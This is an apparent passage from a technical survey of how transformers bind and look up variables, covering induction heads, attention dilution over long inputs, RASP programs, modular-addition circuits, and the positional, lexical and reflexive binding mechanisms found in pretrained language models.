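An induction head needs more than basic matching and copying to track the variables in a program. In `x 7 x 8 x`, the final x's query matches the keys at both the 7 and the 8. If the two scores are equal, the head copies an even mixture of the two values, although a program would have overwritten the 7. To return the latest value, the head must also favour recent positions. In `a=3`, the token before the 3 is the equals sign, so the first layer needs a head that reads from two places back. Elhage and colleagues found first-layer heads that reach further back than one token. They originally reported that the induction heads in their main two-layer model depended on a single previous-token head, but this was partly due to a software bug. Their corrected analysis showed that two of the induction heads also used a head that reads from the last several tokens.

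In an induction head, the earlier head's output goes into the later head's keys. In other pairs of heads, it can go into the later head's queries or values. Feeding it into the values creates a relay, in which one head moves information from position $k$ to position $j$ and the next head moves it to position $i$. The strength of this path is the product of the two attention weights, $A^{(2)}_{ij} A^{(1)}_{jk}$. A relay is a natural way to handle `a=3; b=a; print b`, where the 3 could move to the second `a` and then to the end. Elhage and colleagues found that relays contributed little to their two-layer model's predictions, but suspected that larger models use them more.

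### Dilution in long inputs

All of this relies on the softmax giving most of the weight to the right position. If the match has a score of $s$ and $n$ distractors each have a score of 0, the weight on the match is

$$w = \frac{e^s}{e^s + n}$$

With a score of 4 and two distractors, $w$ is 54.6/56.6, or 0.965. With 1,000 distractors, it is 54.6/1054.6, or about 0.05, and restoring it to 0.965 requires a score of about 10.2. If the number of distractors is multiplied by $c$, the score has to rise by $\ln c$ to keep the weight the same. Here $c$ is 500, so the score has to rise by $\ln 500 \approx 6.2$.

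A weight of 0.05 can still produce the right answer, because each distractor's weight is only about 0.001. If the distractors hold the ten digits equally often, they add the same weight to every digit, and the correct one ends up slightly ahead. But the match has only $e^4$, or about 55, times the weight of a single distractor. If the distractors contain at least 55 more copies of some wrong digit than of the correct one, the wrong digit gets more weight. With a long input, a lookup that used to work can therefore come close to just picking the most common value.

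In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that training cannot make the scores large enough to keep attention focused on a few positions at every input length. A transformer with fixed weights and a finite vocabulary can only produce scores within some fixed range, however long the input is. If the width of that range is $\delta$, each of $n$ positions has an attention weight of at most $e^\delta / n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. They also trained a small network with one attention head to pick out the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head focused sharply on the right item at those sizes, but its attention weights became closer to uniform as the sets got larger.

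How soon this matters depends on $\delta$. Veličković and colleagues ran two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in each head. The gap averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger one. Even if every other token has the lowest score, a gap of 5.7 gives the top token a weight of only about 0.07 among 4,000. But the widest gap in the smaller model was 14.8, which would allow a weight above 0.99. The averages include heads that don't need to single out one token, so they don't show that the heads responsible for lookups are too weak, but those heads would need gaps far above average.

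Widening the gap takes larger query and key matrices, and Veličković and colleagues warn that this encourages overfitting and makes it more likely that the wrong item gets the top score. Another option is to adjust the scores to the length of the input. *TabICLv2* (2026) describes a method by Nakanishi that multiplies all scores by $s \log n$, where $s$ is now a learned number. If the match leads every distractor by $\Delta$ before this scaling, its weight is roughly

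$$\frac{1}{1 + n^{\,1 - s\Delta}}$$

which stays high at any length provided that $s\Delta$ is above 1. For $s = 0.43$ and $n = 1{,}000$, a lead of 4 gives a weight of 0.99, but a lead of 2 gives only 0.28, and that weight keeps falling as the input grows. So the method preserves clear matches and does not rescue weak ones.

In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason for the logarithm. They prove that, in a simplified model of attention, scaling the scores by less than the logarithmic factor makes all the token vectors collapse towards one direction, while scaling by more makes each token attend only to itself. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) instead replaces the softmax with a function that can give irrelevant positions a weight of exactly zero. However, according to *TabICLv2*, replacements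 for the softmax need specialised implementations and don't work with the fast attention software built for the softmax.

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution in a small language model (0.6 billion parameters) that they had trained to name the relevant document among 256 in its input. The model was right 95.8% of the time with 500 documents and 0.2% of the time with 10,000. In one of its later layers, the relevant document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The output shrank by only about a third, so the following layers received a vector of similar size that consisted almost entirely of irrelevant material.

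Besides dilution, the heads failed to find the relevant document more often as the number of documents grew. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer still gave the relevant document the highest score for 33% of queries, although the model named it for only 19%. With 10,000 documents, at least one head did so for only 8% of queries. Scaling the scores by $\log n$ raised accuracy at 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%, and cutting the input down to a shortlist partway through the network raised it to 18.8%. These large improvements come close to what seems achievable with a model of this size. The accuracy of a conventional search system built from the same language model, which compares one vector per document with the query, also fell from 95.5% to 20.2%. Much of the remaining difficulty therefore comes from the task, which includes many documents chosen to resemble the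 right one.

### Keys as roles, values as fillers

Retrieval by attention resembles Smolensky's retrieval from outer products, where overlap between roles mixes other fillers into the answer. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) develops the comparison by treating keys as roles and values as fillers. A query retrieves a filler according to how similar the query is to the stored roles. The residual stream adds many of these role-filler pairs together. In the induction head above, the key `x` at position 2 is the role and the 7 is its filler. The first-layer head bound the two by putting them in the same vector, and the induction head retrieved the 7.

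The softmax makes an important difference to the arithmetic. Take the roles $r_x = (1, 0)$, $r_y = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $r_z = (0.6, -0.8)$, with x holding 3 and both y and z holding 7. Looking up x in the summed outer products gave 1 for the 3 and 1.2 for the 7, which is the wrong answer. Now use the roles as keys, look up x with the query $r_x$, and multiply the dot products by 10 before applying the softmax. The scores are 10, 6 and 6, and the weight on the 3 is

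$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + 2e^6} = \frac{1}{1 + 2e^{-4}} \approx 0.965$$

With these three roles, exact retrieval from the summed outer products was impossible. Attention avoids this problem because it keeps every key and value separate instead of adding them into one matrix, and because the exponential widens the gap between full and partial matches. How much it widens the gap depends on the multiplier. If the scores are 1, 0.6 and 0.6, the 3 gets a weight of only 0.43 and the answer is wrong again.

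Dhayalkar gives three conditions under which attention comes close to proper role-filler retrieval. The keys should be nearly at right angles to one another, each query should put its weight on few positions, and normalisation should keep the vectors' sizes consistent. The example suggests that the first condition can be relaxed if the scores are large enough, because retrieval depends on how far the right key's score exceeds the others. The second condition is hard to meet when inputs are long.

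Dhayalkar acknowledges that real models satisfy these conditions only approximately. Their keys overlap, single heads do several jobs, and successive layers mix roles with fillers until it is unclear which filler belongs to which role. He suggests this could explain errors such as confusing two variables, and proposes ways to test it. For example, researchers could insert artificial role-filler pairs into a network and measure how well they can recover each filler from its role as the number of pairs increases.

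He did not run these tests, so the reading is an interpretation, not a finding about trained models. Every attention head has keys and values, including heads that do nothing like variable binding, so anyone can describe any head in these terms. The description becomes informative only when an experiment shows that a head's keys encode variables and its values encode what those variables hold.

### Programs that attention can express

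A programming language gives a more exact picture of what attention can do. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed one called RASP, in which every operation corresponds to a part of a transformer. `select` compares a key at every position with a query at every position and marks the pairs that satisfy a condition, as a query-key circuit does. `aggregate` averages the values at the marked positions, like an output-value circuit. Operations on single positions correspond to MLP layers. An induction head takes two lines:

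```
previous = aggregate(select(indices, indices-1, ==), tokens)
answer   = aggregate(select(previous, tokens, ==), tokens)
```

The first line gives each position the token before it. The second finds the positions whose previous token equals the current token and copies the token at those positions. For `x 7 y 3 x`, the last entry of `answer` is 7. Each `aggregate` becomes an attention head, which must be in a later layer than anything it depends on, so this program needs two layers with one head each. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that converts RASP programs into transformer weights.

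RASP has no loops that run for as long as the input requires, because a transformer applies a fixed number of layers in a single pass. The obvious program for following a chain of variables must therefore include a separate lookup for each link.

A program in RASP proves that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on eight tasks, giving each network the number of layers and heads that their program for the task required. The best networks reached at least 99.5% accuracy on seven tasks and 96% on the eighth. But the networks' attention patterns clearly matched the program on only one task, counting how often each token occurs in an input with a start token. In the network trained to reverse a sequence, the second layer's head read from the opposite end, as in the program, but the network computed the sequence's length differently.

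The trained networks differed more from the program on sorting. The program compares tokens with one another and needs two layers, yet networks with one layer reached 99% accuracy. Their attention was nearly uniform, and Weiss and colleagues conclude that they used the limited alphabet to count each letter and write out the right number of each in order. This works well for the letters in training, but it offers no obvious way to place a new one. Weiss and colleagues also trained networks to match the program's attention patterns on sorting and two other tasks. These networks reached over 99% accuracy, with patterns similar to the program's. So the networks could represent these solutions, but training on correct answers alone did not always lead to them.

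Expressibility may still help to predict what transformers learn. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, conjecture that a transformer tends to generalise to longer inputs if two conditions hold. A short program in RASP-L, their restricted version of RASP, must solve the task at every length, and the training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths. They trained transformers to count from one number to another on sequences of up to 50 numbers, and the transformers were nearly perfect on sequences of 100. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) summarises results across several tasks. Transformers generalised to longer inputs on counting, sorting, finding the most common token, and copying sequences without repeated tokens. They failed on three tasks for which nobody had a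 RASP-L program: addition, parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones), and copying sequences with repeats.

The difference between the two copying tasks is what we would expect from an induction head. Without repeats, the current token has exactly one earlier match, and the next token to write is the one that followed that match. If tokens repeat, there are several matches, and the current token alone doesn't determine which one to continue from.

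Zhou and colleagues claim only that the existence of a short program predicts generalisation, not that the trained weights resemble the program. Their definition of what a transformer can represent also allows infinitely large weights, which keep the softmax sharp at any length and so remove the dilution problem by assumption. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) casts doubt on whether a short program makes a task easy to learn. A small transformer might find the program by chance, but a large, randomly initialised one probably mixes many computations together, at least until one proves useful enough to strengthen.

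## How small transformers bind variables

Researchers can sometimes trace how a two-layer transformer solves a problem all the way from input to answer. Exoo, Bietti and Sous do this in *Assign and Add* for a model that looks up variables and adds modulo 59 (so 58+1 gives 0). A typical problem is `c=1,f=17,a=42,f+19=?`, and there are 12 variables in all. The model has one attention head per layer and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. Exoo and colleagues left out normalisation and the first MLP layer, which the task did not require, to make the model easier to interpret.

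### From names to numbers

The model receives each problem as 16 tokens. The assignments come first, without equals signs and with padding scattered between them at random, so that the model can't rely on fixed positions. Then come the plus sign, the two operands, and an equals sign, where the model has to predict the answer. Leaving out the padding, the example looks like this:

| Position | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
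|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | c | 1 | f | 17 | a | 42 | + | f | 19 | = |
| Copied in layer 1 | | c | | f | | a | | | | f, 19 |

In layer 1, an attention head reads from the variable just before each number in an assignment and copies its name to the number's position. The vector at position 8 then contains both the number 17 and the name f, so the two are bound. The head's weights produce high scores for variables when it attends from a number, and among the positions where a variable could be, the nearest one to the left scores highest. At the equals sign, the same head reads from the two operand positions instead and picks up the name f.

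In layer 2, the equals sign reads from the numbers whose vectors contain the names it picked up. Exoo and colleagues multiplied out the matrices for every pair of variable names and found the score was highest when the names were the same. The f at position 15 therefore matches the f at position 8, and the head copies the 17. It reads the 19 directly from position 14. This is an induction head with an extra step, because the equals sign is not the name to look up and has to fetch that name first.

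The MLP layer does the addition. If the second head splits its attention evenly between the two numbers, the vector that reaches the MLP is proportional to

$$M e(17) + M e(19)$$

where $M = W_O W_V$ is the matrix that determines what this head copies. The model's actual vectors pointed in almost exactly this direction. They were also nearly the same for `b 3 + b 4 =`, where b is 3, as for `+ 3 4 =`, so the MLP performs the same addition whether the model has looked a number up or read it directly. When Exoo and colleagues bypassed attention and fed these sums into the MLP for all pairs of numbers, the output was right 99.94% of the time.

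In this arrangement, the model binds numbers to variable names but not to the roles of first and second operand. That doesn't matter for addition, but a circuit of this form couldn't subtract, because the same sum of vectors would represent both 7−3 and 3−7.

The evidence for the addition step is stronger than the evidence for the lookup. The 99.94% result shows directly that the last part of the network can add any two numbers that reach it. The account of the lookup rests on attention patterns and weights rather than interchange interventions, though the patterns and weights are consistent with each other.

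### Adding on a circle

This MLP layer adds numbers using a method that also works for pairs that were not in its training data, rather than by memorising the answer to every pair. In a small example with modulus 5, the numbers 0 to 4 sit around a circle, 72° apart, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. Adding these angles gives 504°, which is a full turn plus 144°, the position of 2. This is the right answer, because 3 + 4 = 7, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

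To turn the angle into an answer, the network gives each candidate $q$ a score that is highest when its angle matches the total:

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{p}(n + m - q)\right)$$

Here $n$ and $m$ are the numbers to add, $p$ is the modulus, and $k$ is the frequency. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 72° apart, and at frequency 2 they are 144° apart. For 3+4 the scores are:

| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
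|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The right answer scores 1 at every frequency, while wrong answers score high at some frequencies and low at others. Using several frequencies matters more when the modulus is large. With modulus 59, the right answer's neighbours score 0.994 at frequency 1, so they would be very hard to tell from the right answer using that frequency alone.

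The network still needs the cosine of a sum of angles, and it starts with a separate cosine for each number. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gives a set of weights that solves this with a single hidden layer. Each hidden unit adds one cosine for $n$ and one for $m$, then squares the total. Writing $A = 2\pi kn/p + \varphi$ and $B = 2\pi km/p + \varphi'$, the result is

$$(\cos A + \cos B)^2 = \cos(A+B) + \cos(A-B) + \cos^2 A + \cos^2 B$$

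The first term on the right contains the sum of the angles. The unit's output weight for candidate $q$ is $\cos(2\pi kq/p + \varphi + \varphi')$. Multiplying this by the first term produces half the score above, and the offsets $\varphi$ and $\varphi'$ cancel. They don't cancel in the other terms, so those terms average to nearly zero if many units share a frequency but have different random offsets. Gromov found that ordinary gradient descent arrives at a very similar solution. He derived the solution for units that square their input, but the same weights also work with standard units if there are more of them.

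In *Assign and Add*, both numbers pass through the same matrix $M$, so their offsets are equal. Some of the squared terms therefore remain, and they raise the scores of $2n$ and $2m$. In the idealised version that Exoo and colleagues analyse, $n+m$ scores 2, $2n$ and $2m$ score 1 each, and everything else scores 0. For 3+4 modulo 5, the correct answer, 2, gets a score of 2, the wrong answers 1 and 3 get 1 each, and 0 and 4 get 0. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a fully connected network that also treats both numbers alike, with modulus 23 and 512 hidden units. Each unit learned one frequency, all 11 possible frequencies appeared, and each unit's output offset was twice its input offset, as the cancellation requires.

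Exoo and colleagues compared the inputs to their model's MLP units with Gromov's formula and report a near-perfect match. This shows that the units use periodic features, but other methods use them too. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues found that one-layer transformers add angles on circles, and later work found that different training settings can lead to qualitatively different mechanisms. One alternative to the clock-like method of adding angles is called the pizza algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the clock formula explains 81% of the variation in the outputs of an artificial pizza network, and the pizza formula explains 81% for an artificial clock network, so a good fit alone does not identify the method. Which method the MLP uses matters little for binding, provided that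 it adds whatever numbers the attention heads deliver.

### New sums and new positions

The training data left out about 30% of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers. If 1+3 was missing, so was every problem that led to it, such as `c=1,c+3`. The model still got 99.4% of these missing sums right. It can learn the angles of 1 and 3 from other sums, so the circle method gives the right answer without any example of 1+3. Models trained on different amounts of data needed about a quarter of the possible pairs before they could solve the rest.

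Certain variables also never appeared on one side of the addition in training. For example, the model might see `b=17` with `14+b`, but never b on the left. It solved 99.6% of problems with variables in these new positions. It could handle problems with two variables only if training included at least one of them for every five problems without variables.

These tests recombine 12 variables and 59 numbers that all occurred in training, so the results do not show what the model would do with a thirteenth variable or an unfamiliar number token. There is reason to doubt that it would handle either, because the MLP can add a number only if the model has learned an angle for it, and the second layer matches names using scores learned from those 12 names.

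The detailed analysis also comes mainly from one training run. Exoo and colleagues expect the mechanism to be the same in other runs, and they show that accuracy in a second run made the same jumps at different times.

### Addition before variables

The model learned its two skills separately. In the first 5,000 training steps, it learned to add numbers that were given directly, reaching 100% accuracy on these problems. Some of the structure for binding was already forming towards the end of this phase, since the variable's name could be read from the vector of its number about 80% of the time.

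Accuracy on problems with variables then jumped between steps 5,300 and 5,400. Just before the jump, the equals sign read only from operands that were numbers, so it had no name to look up. Just after it, the equals sign read from both operand positions, and the second layer clearly matched each name with itself. Once the lookup worked, the existing addition circuit could add the values.

In the last phase, between about steps 14,500 and 16,000, the model learned to handle variables in unfamiliar positions. Until then, it had failed completely on two-variable sums with b as the right-hand operand. (The paper is inconsistent about which side of the sum b was missing from in training.) In layer 1 the equals sign attended less to b than to other variables, and in layer 2 it then failed to retrieve b's value. In the second run, the variable learned late was k, as the left-hand operand. So for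 thousands of steps the model had a lookup that worked well for most variables and not at all for one variable in one position. We would not expect this if it had learned a single rule for all variables at once.

A theoretical analysis in *Assign and Add* suggests why the lookup might form name by name. Suppose that addition and the first layer already work, and that the second layer attends only to the operands. Problems with one variable then produce a gradient whose main effect is to add

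$$\sum_v u_v (u_v + p_T)^\top$$

to the matrix that computes the second layer's attention scores. Here $u_v$ is the vector that the first layer writes for variable $v$, and $p_T$ marks the last position. The part $u_v u_v^\top$ raises the score when the name at the equals sign matches the name attached to a number. Training strengthens this match because the MLP can already use the right number once it arrives. The sum has one term for each variable in the training data, so a new variable with an unrelated vector would get no term.

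For simplicity, the derivation assumes that the vectors for different tokens are at right angles, that each problem contains a single assignment, and that the input is much longer than the number of variables. The last assumption hardly applies to the model in the experiment, which had 16 tokens and 12 variables. The theorem shows that gradient descent can produce such a lookup once addition works, but it does not establish that this is exactly why the lookup formed in the experiment.

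### Symbols without fixed values

In *Assign and Add*, the token 17 always stands for the same number, so training can give it a permanent place on the circle. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained transformers on letters with no fixed meaning. Each sequence contains up to 200 equations such as `kb=i`, where each letter stands for an element of a group. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into another element of the set and satisfies certain rules. Examples include the numbers 0 to 4 under addition modulo 5, and the rotations and reflections of a triangle. The sequences share only 16 letters, so a k that means 0 in one sequence might mean 3 or a reflection in another. Giving each letter a permanent place on a circle therefore wouldn't help, and the model has to work out each answer from how the letters combine in the sequence.

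The main model had four layers, eight heads per layer, and a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions. Given enough equations, it reached near-perfect accuracy, even when neither the equation being tested nor its reversed form (`bk` for `kb`) had appeared earlier. Narrower models were much less accurate, getting 13% right with 128 dimensions, the width used in *Assign and Add*, and 61% with 256. Todd and colleagues identified three mechanisms besides copying an answer that already appears in the sequence.

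1. The model copies the answer from the reversed equation, reading `kb` from `bk`. One head in the last layer does this, and it also does the exact copying. Transferring its output from a sequence where the exact answer could be copied to one where it couldn't raised the probability of that answer by 0.91 on average. No other head had an effect above 0.08.
2. It recognises the identity, the element that leaves others unchanged. After `dc=c`, d must be the identity, so `dp` must be p. One head raises the scores of both letters in the question, and the copying head lowers the score of the identity.
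3. It excludes impossible answers. In a group, combining one element with two different elements never gives the same result. Take `mm=r, mt=k, tr=m`, followed by `mr`. The letters that belong to this group are k, m, r and t. The first two equations start with m, which rules out r and k, and the third ends with r, which rules out m. Only t is left.

Copying in either direction could solve about 80% of ordinary training problems. When Todd and colleagues excluded the problems that copying could solve, recognising the identity could solve about 29% of the rest and ruling out answers another 39%. Chaining equations together, using the rule that $(xy)z = x(yz)$, could solve another 17%, but the model was much less reliable at this. On problems designed to require chaining, it was right 60% of the time with 50 equations and 40% with 200.

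Todd and colleagues also used interventions to test the third mechanism. They looked for a 16-dimensional part of the last layer's attention output that represents which letters belong to the group, and replaced this part with its value from another sequence. If the account is right, the model should then start from the other sequence's letters and remove the ones that its own sequence rules out. The model gave the predicted answer 99.8% of the time. This is weaker evidence than swapping a component chosen in advance, because they had trained the choice of dimensions to produce this result. But they could also read from these dimensions whether a letter belonged to the group.

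The mechanisms carried over, with near-perfect accuracy, to three eight-element groups that were not in the training data. The model did worse on quasigroups, whose tables contain every element once in each row and column but need not allow chaining. It got at most 50% of the quasigroup problems right overall, but solved nearly all of those that can be solved by exclusion. So it had learned something that applies beyond its training groups, as long as the new structure obeys the relevant rule.

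The model also applied rules where they do not hold. In some groups, `kb` and `bk` have different answers. When the model had the reversed equation to copy from in these groups, the letter the copying head promoted most was right only 32.5% of the time, although 97% of the time it was the letter the head attended to most. This head finds the letter to copy by matching the equation, whether or not reversing it is valid.

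The experiment is stronger evidence than *Assign and Add* that a transformer can use symbols whose values exist only in the input. But all 16 letters appeared in training, so it doesn't test unseen symbols. No equation in the sequence directly defines a letter, either. The model infers how each letter behaves from several equations and doesn't need to assign it a value.

### Positions as roles

A role can also be a place in an expression, as in the task that *Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) analyses. Suppose the input contains `A=red`, `B=blue`, `D=pink` and the example `B S D = pink blue pink`, and the model must evaluate `A S B`. The example defines S as a function that outputs the colour of the expression's third symbol, then the first, then the third again, so the answer is blue red blue.

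Tang and colleagues trained a transformer with an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes out the colours one by one. Each had two layers. It trained on 10,000 problems and got 94% of 2,000 others right, where the combinations of colours and functions were new but the six colours and nine symbols were not. They describe the mechanism in three steps:

1. In the example, each output colour looks up its symbol and records where that symbol stood. Pink comes from D, in third place, and blue from B, in first place, so the example becomes 3, 1, 3.
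2. The colours in the assignments pick up the positions of their symbols in the question. Red is now linked to 1, because A comes first, and blue is linked to 3.
3. The decoder goes through 3, 1, 3. At each step, one head finds the colour linked to that number and copies it to the output.

In the last step, the queries contain positions from the example and the keys contain positions from the question. The colour passes separately through the head's value matrix. This resembles Smolensky's separation of roles and fillers, with the position as the role and the colour as the filler. Keeping them separate also lets the model apply a function without storing what the function does. Tang and colleagues tried to read the function's identity from the network's vectors and did no better than chance.

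To test this account, Tang and colleagues swapped the position codes of A and B on the key side and left the queries unchanged. The head that copies colours then shifted its attention from the correct colour to the other one, whereas randomly shuffling the positions had no systematic effect. The output changed less, with accuracy falling only from 94% to 76%, which they attribute to other heads that do similar work. Removing any single head also did little damage. So the swap confirms that position codes direct the main copying head's attention, but the circuit they found does not fully control the answer.

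A second model with three layers in each half, longer outputs and up to five arguments per function reached 96% accuracy, and its main heads had the same roles. But the mechanism depends heavily on the format. Writing `S A B` instead of `A S B` reduced accuracy to chance, because the function symbol had always come second. The slots can hold different contents and move with the expression, but the layout inside the expression cannot change.

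### Registers that can be overwritten

Programs also change the values of variables, so a model has to track which value is current. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (Soni, Traylor and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a task from research on human working memory. The task has two registers, which act as variables. Each step gives the model an instruction, a register and a symbol, such as `Store Reg0 Sym5`. The model first classifies the symbol as the same as or different from the one currently in that register. The new symbol then replaces the old one if the instruction is Store, and the register stays as it was if the instruction is Ignore. After `Store Reg0 Sym5` and `Ignore Reg0 Sym2`, Reg0 still holds Sym5, so the correct answer for a next step with `Reg0 Sym5` is "same".

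Soni and colleagues analysed a model that reached 100% accuracy with two layers, two heads per layer and no MLP layers. Its keys combined the instruction, the register and the symbol. In the second layer, steps with Store received 86.8% of the attention and steps with Ignore 0.4%. When the researchers replaced only a step's keys with those from a sequence where Store had become Ignore, attention moved away from that step every time. Replacing the queries with queries for the other register moved attention to the symbol stored there. The keys therefore determine whether a symbol counts as stored and in which register, while the queries determine which register the model reads. When two symbols have been stored in the same register, the model reads the later one, so it passes a test of reassignment that a plain lookup by name would fail.

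Control experiments show that this mechanism depends on the training data as well as the architecture. When the two registers never shared symbols and ignored symbols came from a separate set, the same kind of network learned the task without learning to store or to select a register. When ignored symbols came from the registers' own sets instead, the network learned to tell Store from Ignore but still did not learn to select a register. If a symbol already reveals which register it belongs to, training does not require the network to bind the two.

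The mechanism can also be missing when accuracy is high. Of 20 networks trained on the full task from different random starting weights, five reached 100% accuracy and the other 15 scored between 94% and 99.99%. Those five generally did better on the intervention tests than the others, some of which scored as low as 49%.

Soni and colleagues then tested combinations of symbols and registers that training had left out. When 5% of the symbols were each missing from one register, networks trained on the full task got 99.7% of the new combinations right, and with 60% missing they got 95.3%. Networks from the two control versions got 88.6% and 77.2%. This fits the idea that binding helps with recombination, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of binding, because the first of these control versions also fell to 80.8% on combinations it had seen. Mixing in unfamiliar combinations seems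 to have disrupted it more generally. The researchers did not test entirely new symbols.

Adding a third register reduced accuracy to 95.4%, even though the network still had access to the whole sequence. Training for twice as long made little difference. Networks that had first learned the two-register task passed 95% on three registers within the first few rounds of training. Prior training on the version with separate symbols helped much less, so familiarity with the tokens and format does not fully explain the benefit.

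## Binding in large pretrained language models

Small transformers learn to bind when their training task demands it. A large language model trains on ordinary text, much of which it could predict from stored facts and familiar phrases, so it might never need to. To find out, researchers give it facts that it can't have stored:

`Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?`

Training data about people called Ann doesn't help a model answer this question. A model that only registered which words occurred could only choose between Pete and Ann at random. Good models usually answer "Ann", even when the list is much longer, and most of the research is about how they use "pie" to retrieve "Ann".

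### Tags, order and lookbacks

Davies and colleagues searched for binding circuitry in the language model LLaMA-13B in 2023. A year later, Feng and Steinhardt proposed that language models use binding IDs, vectors that work like tags. Pete and jam would carry one matching pair of tags, Ann and pie would carry another, and the model would retrieve the name whose tag matches the one on pie. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found that the tags largely record order. A small subspace of the model's vectors encodes whether an item came first, second or third, whatever the item is.

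Prakash and colleagues (2025) describe the retrieval step as a lookback. While reading the list, the model gathers information about both members of a pair in the vector of the later one. To answer the question, an attention head uses one member to find that vector and copies information about the other from it. Induction heads have the same two-step design.

These findings led to the view that a model first works out that pie is in the second clause and then fetches the name from that clause. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, point out that the evidence for this view came from short lists. Feng and Steinhardt used two or three pairs, as did Prakash and colleagues (2025). Two other studies used seven pairs, and in those studies the clause number alone predicted the models' behaviour poorly.

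### Three routes from pie to Ann

Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that models combine the clause number with two other ways of finding the answer. They call the three mechanisms positional, lexical and reflexive.

1. In the positional mechanism, the model converts pie into the number 2, because pie is in the second clause, and fetches the name from clause 2.
2. In the lexical mechanism, the model takes the word from the question and looks for the item bound to it. This suits the question "What does Ann love?". When the model reads "pie" in the list, it can copy Ann's name there from the left, so a later search for Ann ends at pie. It doesn't suit "Who loves pie?", because Ann comes before pie and her vector can't contain a word that the model has not yet reached.
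3. In the reflexive mechanism, the model stores a pointer to Ann at the "pie" in the list. The "pie" in the question picks up this pointer and passes it to the final position, which follows it to Ann. The pointer comes from Ann's own vector and leads back to it, hence the name.

In ordinary use, all three lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore designed pairs of inputs on which they lead to different ones. With two more people in the example, a pair could look like this:

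- Base: `Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie, Tim loves tea, Joe loves ale. Who loves ale?`
- Source: `Tim loves pie, Ann loves jam, Pete loves tea, Joe loves ale. Who loves pie?`

The researchers do an interchange intervention on the residual stream vector at the final position, in the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The output then depends on what the vector carries:

| Content of the vector | What the model looks for in the base | Output |
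|---|---|---|
| A clause number | The name in clause 1 | Pete |
| The word "pie" | The name that goes with pie | Ann |
| A pointer to Tim | Tim | Tim |
| Nothing the model uses | The name that goes with ale | Joe |

They ran such tests on nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine models did two of the ten tasks, and a small Gemma model and a mid-sized Qwen model did all ten. The tasks included ones about people putting objects in rooms, musicians playing instruments, and entries in a Python dictionary. Most tasks had three items per clause, such as a musician, a style and an instrument.

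With 20 clauses, the positional mechanism almost completely determined the output when the vector pointed to the first or last clause, but it accounted for only about 20% of outputs in the middle of the list. There, the other two mechanisms mattered more, and their relative influence depended on word order. The reflexive mechanism dominated when the answer was the first item in a clause, as in "Who loves pie?", and the lexical mechanism dominated when it was the last. Both contributed when the answer was the middle item.

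Many of the remaining outputs matched none of the three predictions, but they clustered around the clause that the positional mechanism pointed to. So the model still represents the clause number in the middle of the list, but less precisely. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the clause number from the model's vectors, it easily distinguished the first and last clauses from the others but confused the middle ones, and more so in longer lists.

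### Pointers without answers

A simpler explanation than a pointer for the output Tim in the table could be that the vector already contains the answer to the source question, which is also Tim. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by choosing source answers that did not occur in the base. In the example, this would mean replacing Tim with Max in the source. If the vector contained the answer, the model would output Max when run on the base, whereas a pointer to Max would fail because Max does not occur there.

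The model did not output the missing answer, which supports the pointer explanation. When the researchers made the same swap one layer later, after retrieval, the model gave the source answer even though the base never mentioned it. The model can therefore name someone who isn't in its input, so a general refusal to do so doesn't explain the first result.

In the small Gemma model, they also blocked attention from the word in the question to its earlier occurrence in the list and to the token just after it. For questions about the first item in a clause, doing this in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6%. The reflexive mechanism predicts this drop, because the pointer to Ann can only be picked up at those positions. When the lexical mechanism could answer the question, accuracy was still 90% after they blocked attention from the question word to every item in the list, at every layer, because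 that mechanism needs only the word itself.

### A formula for the mixture

To see whether the three mechanisms are enough to explain the outputs, Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined them in a formula. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The score for the answer in clause $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

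The first term is a bell curve around $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ varies with position in the list. The other two terms each raise the score of a single clause. For 20 clauses the formula has 44 adjustable numbers: four for the first term and 20 weights for each of the other two. The researchers fitted these numbers to the small Gemma model's outputs on the music task. They used 70% of the 8,000 combinations of the three clauses for fitting and split the rest between validation and testing.

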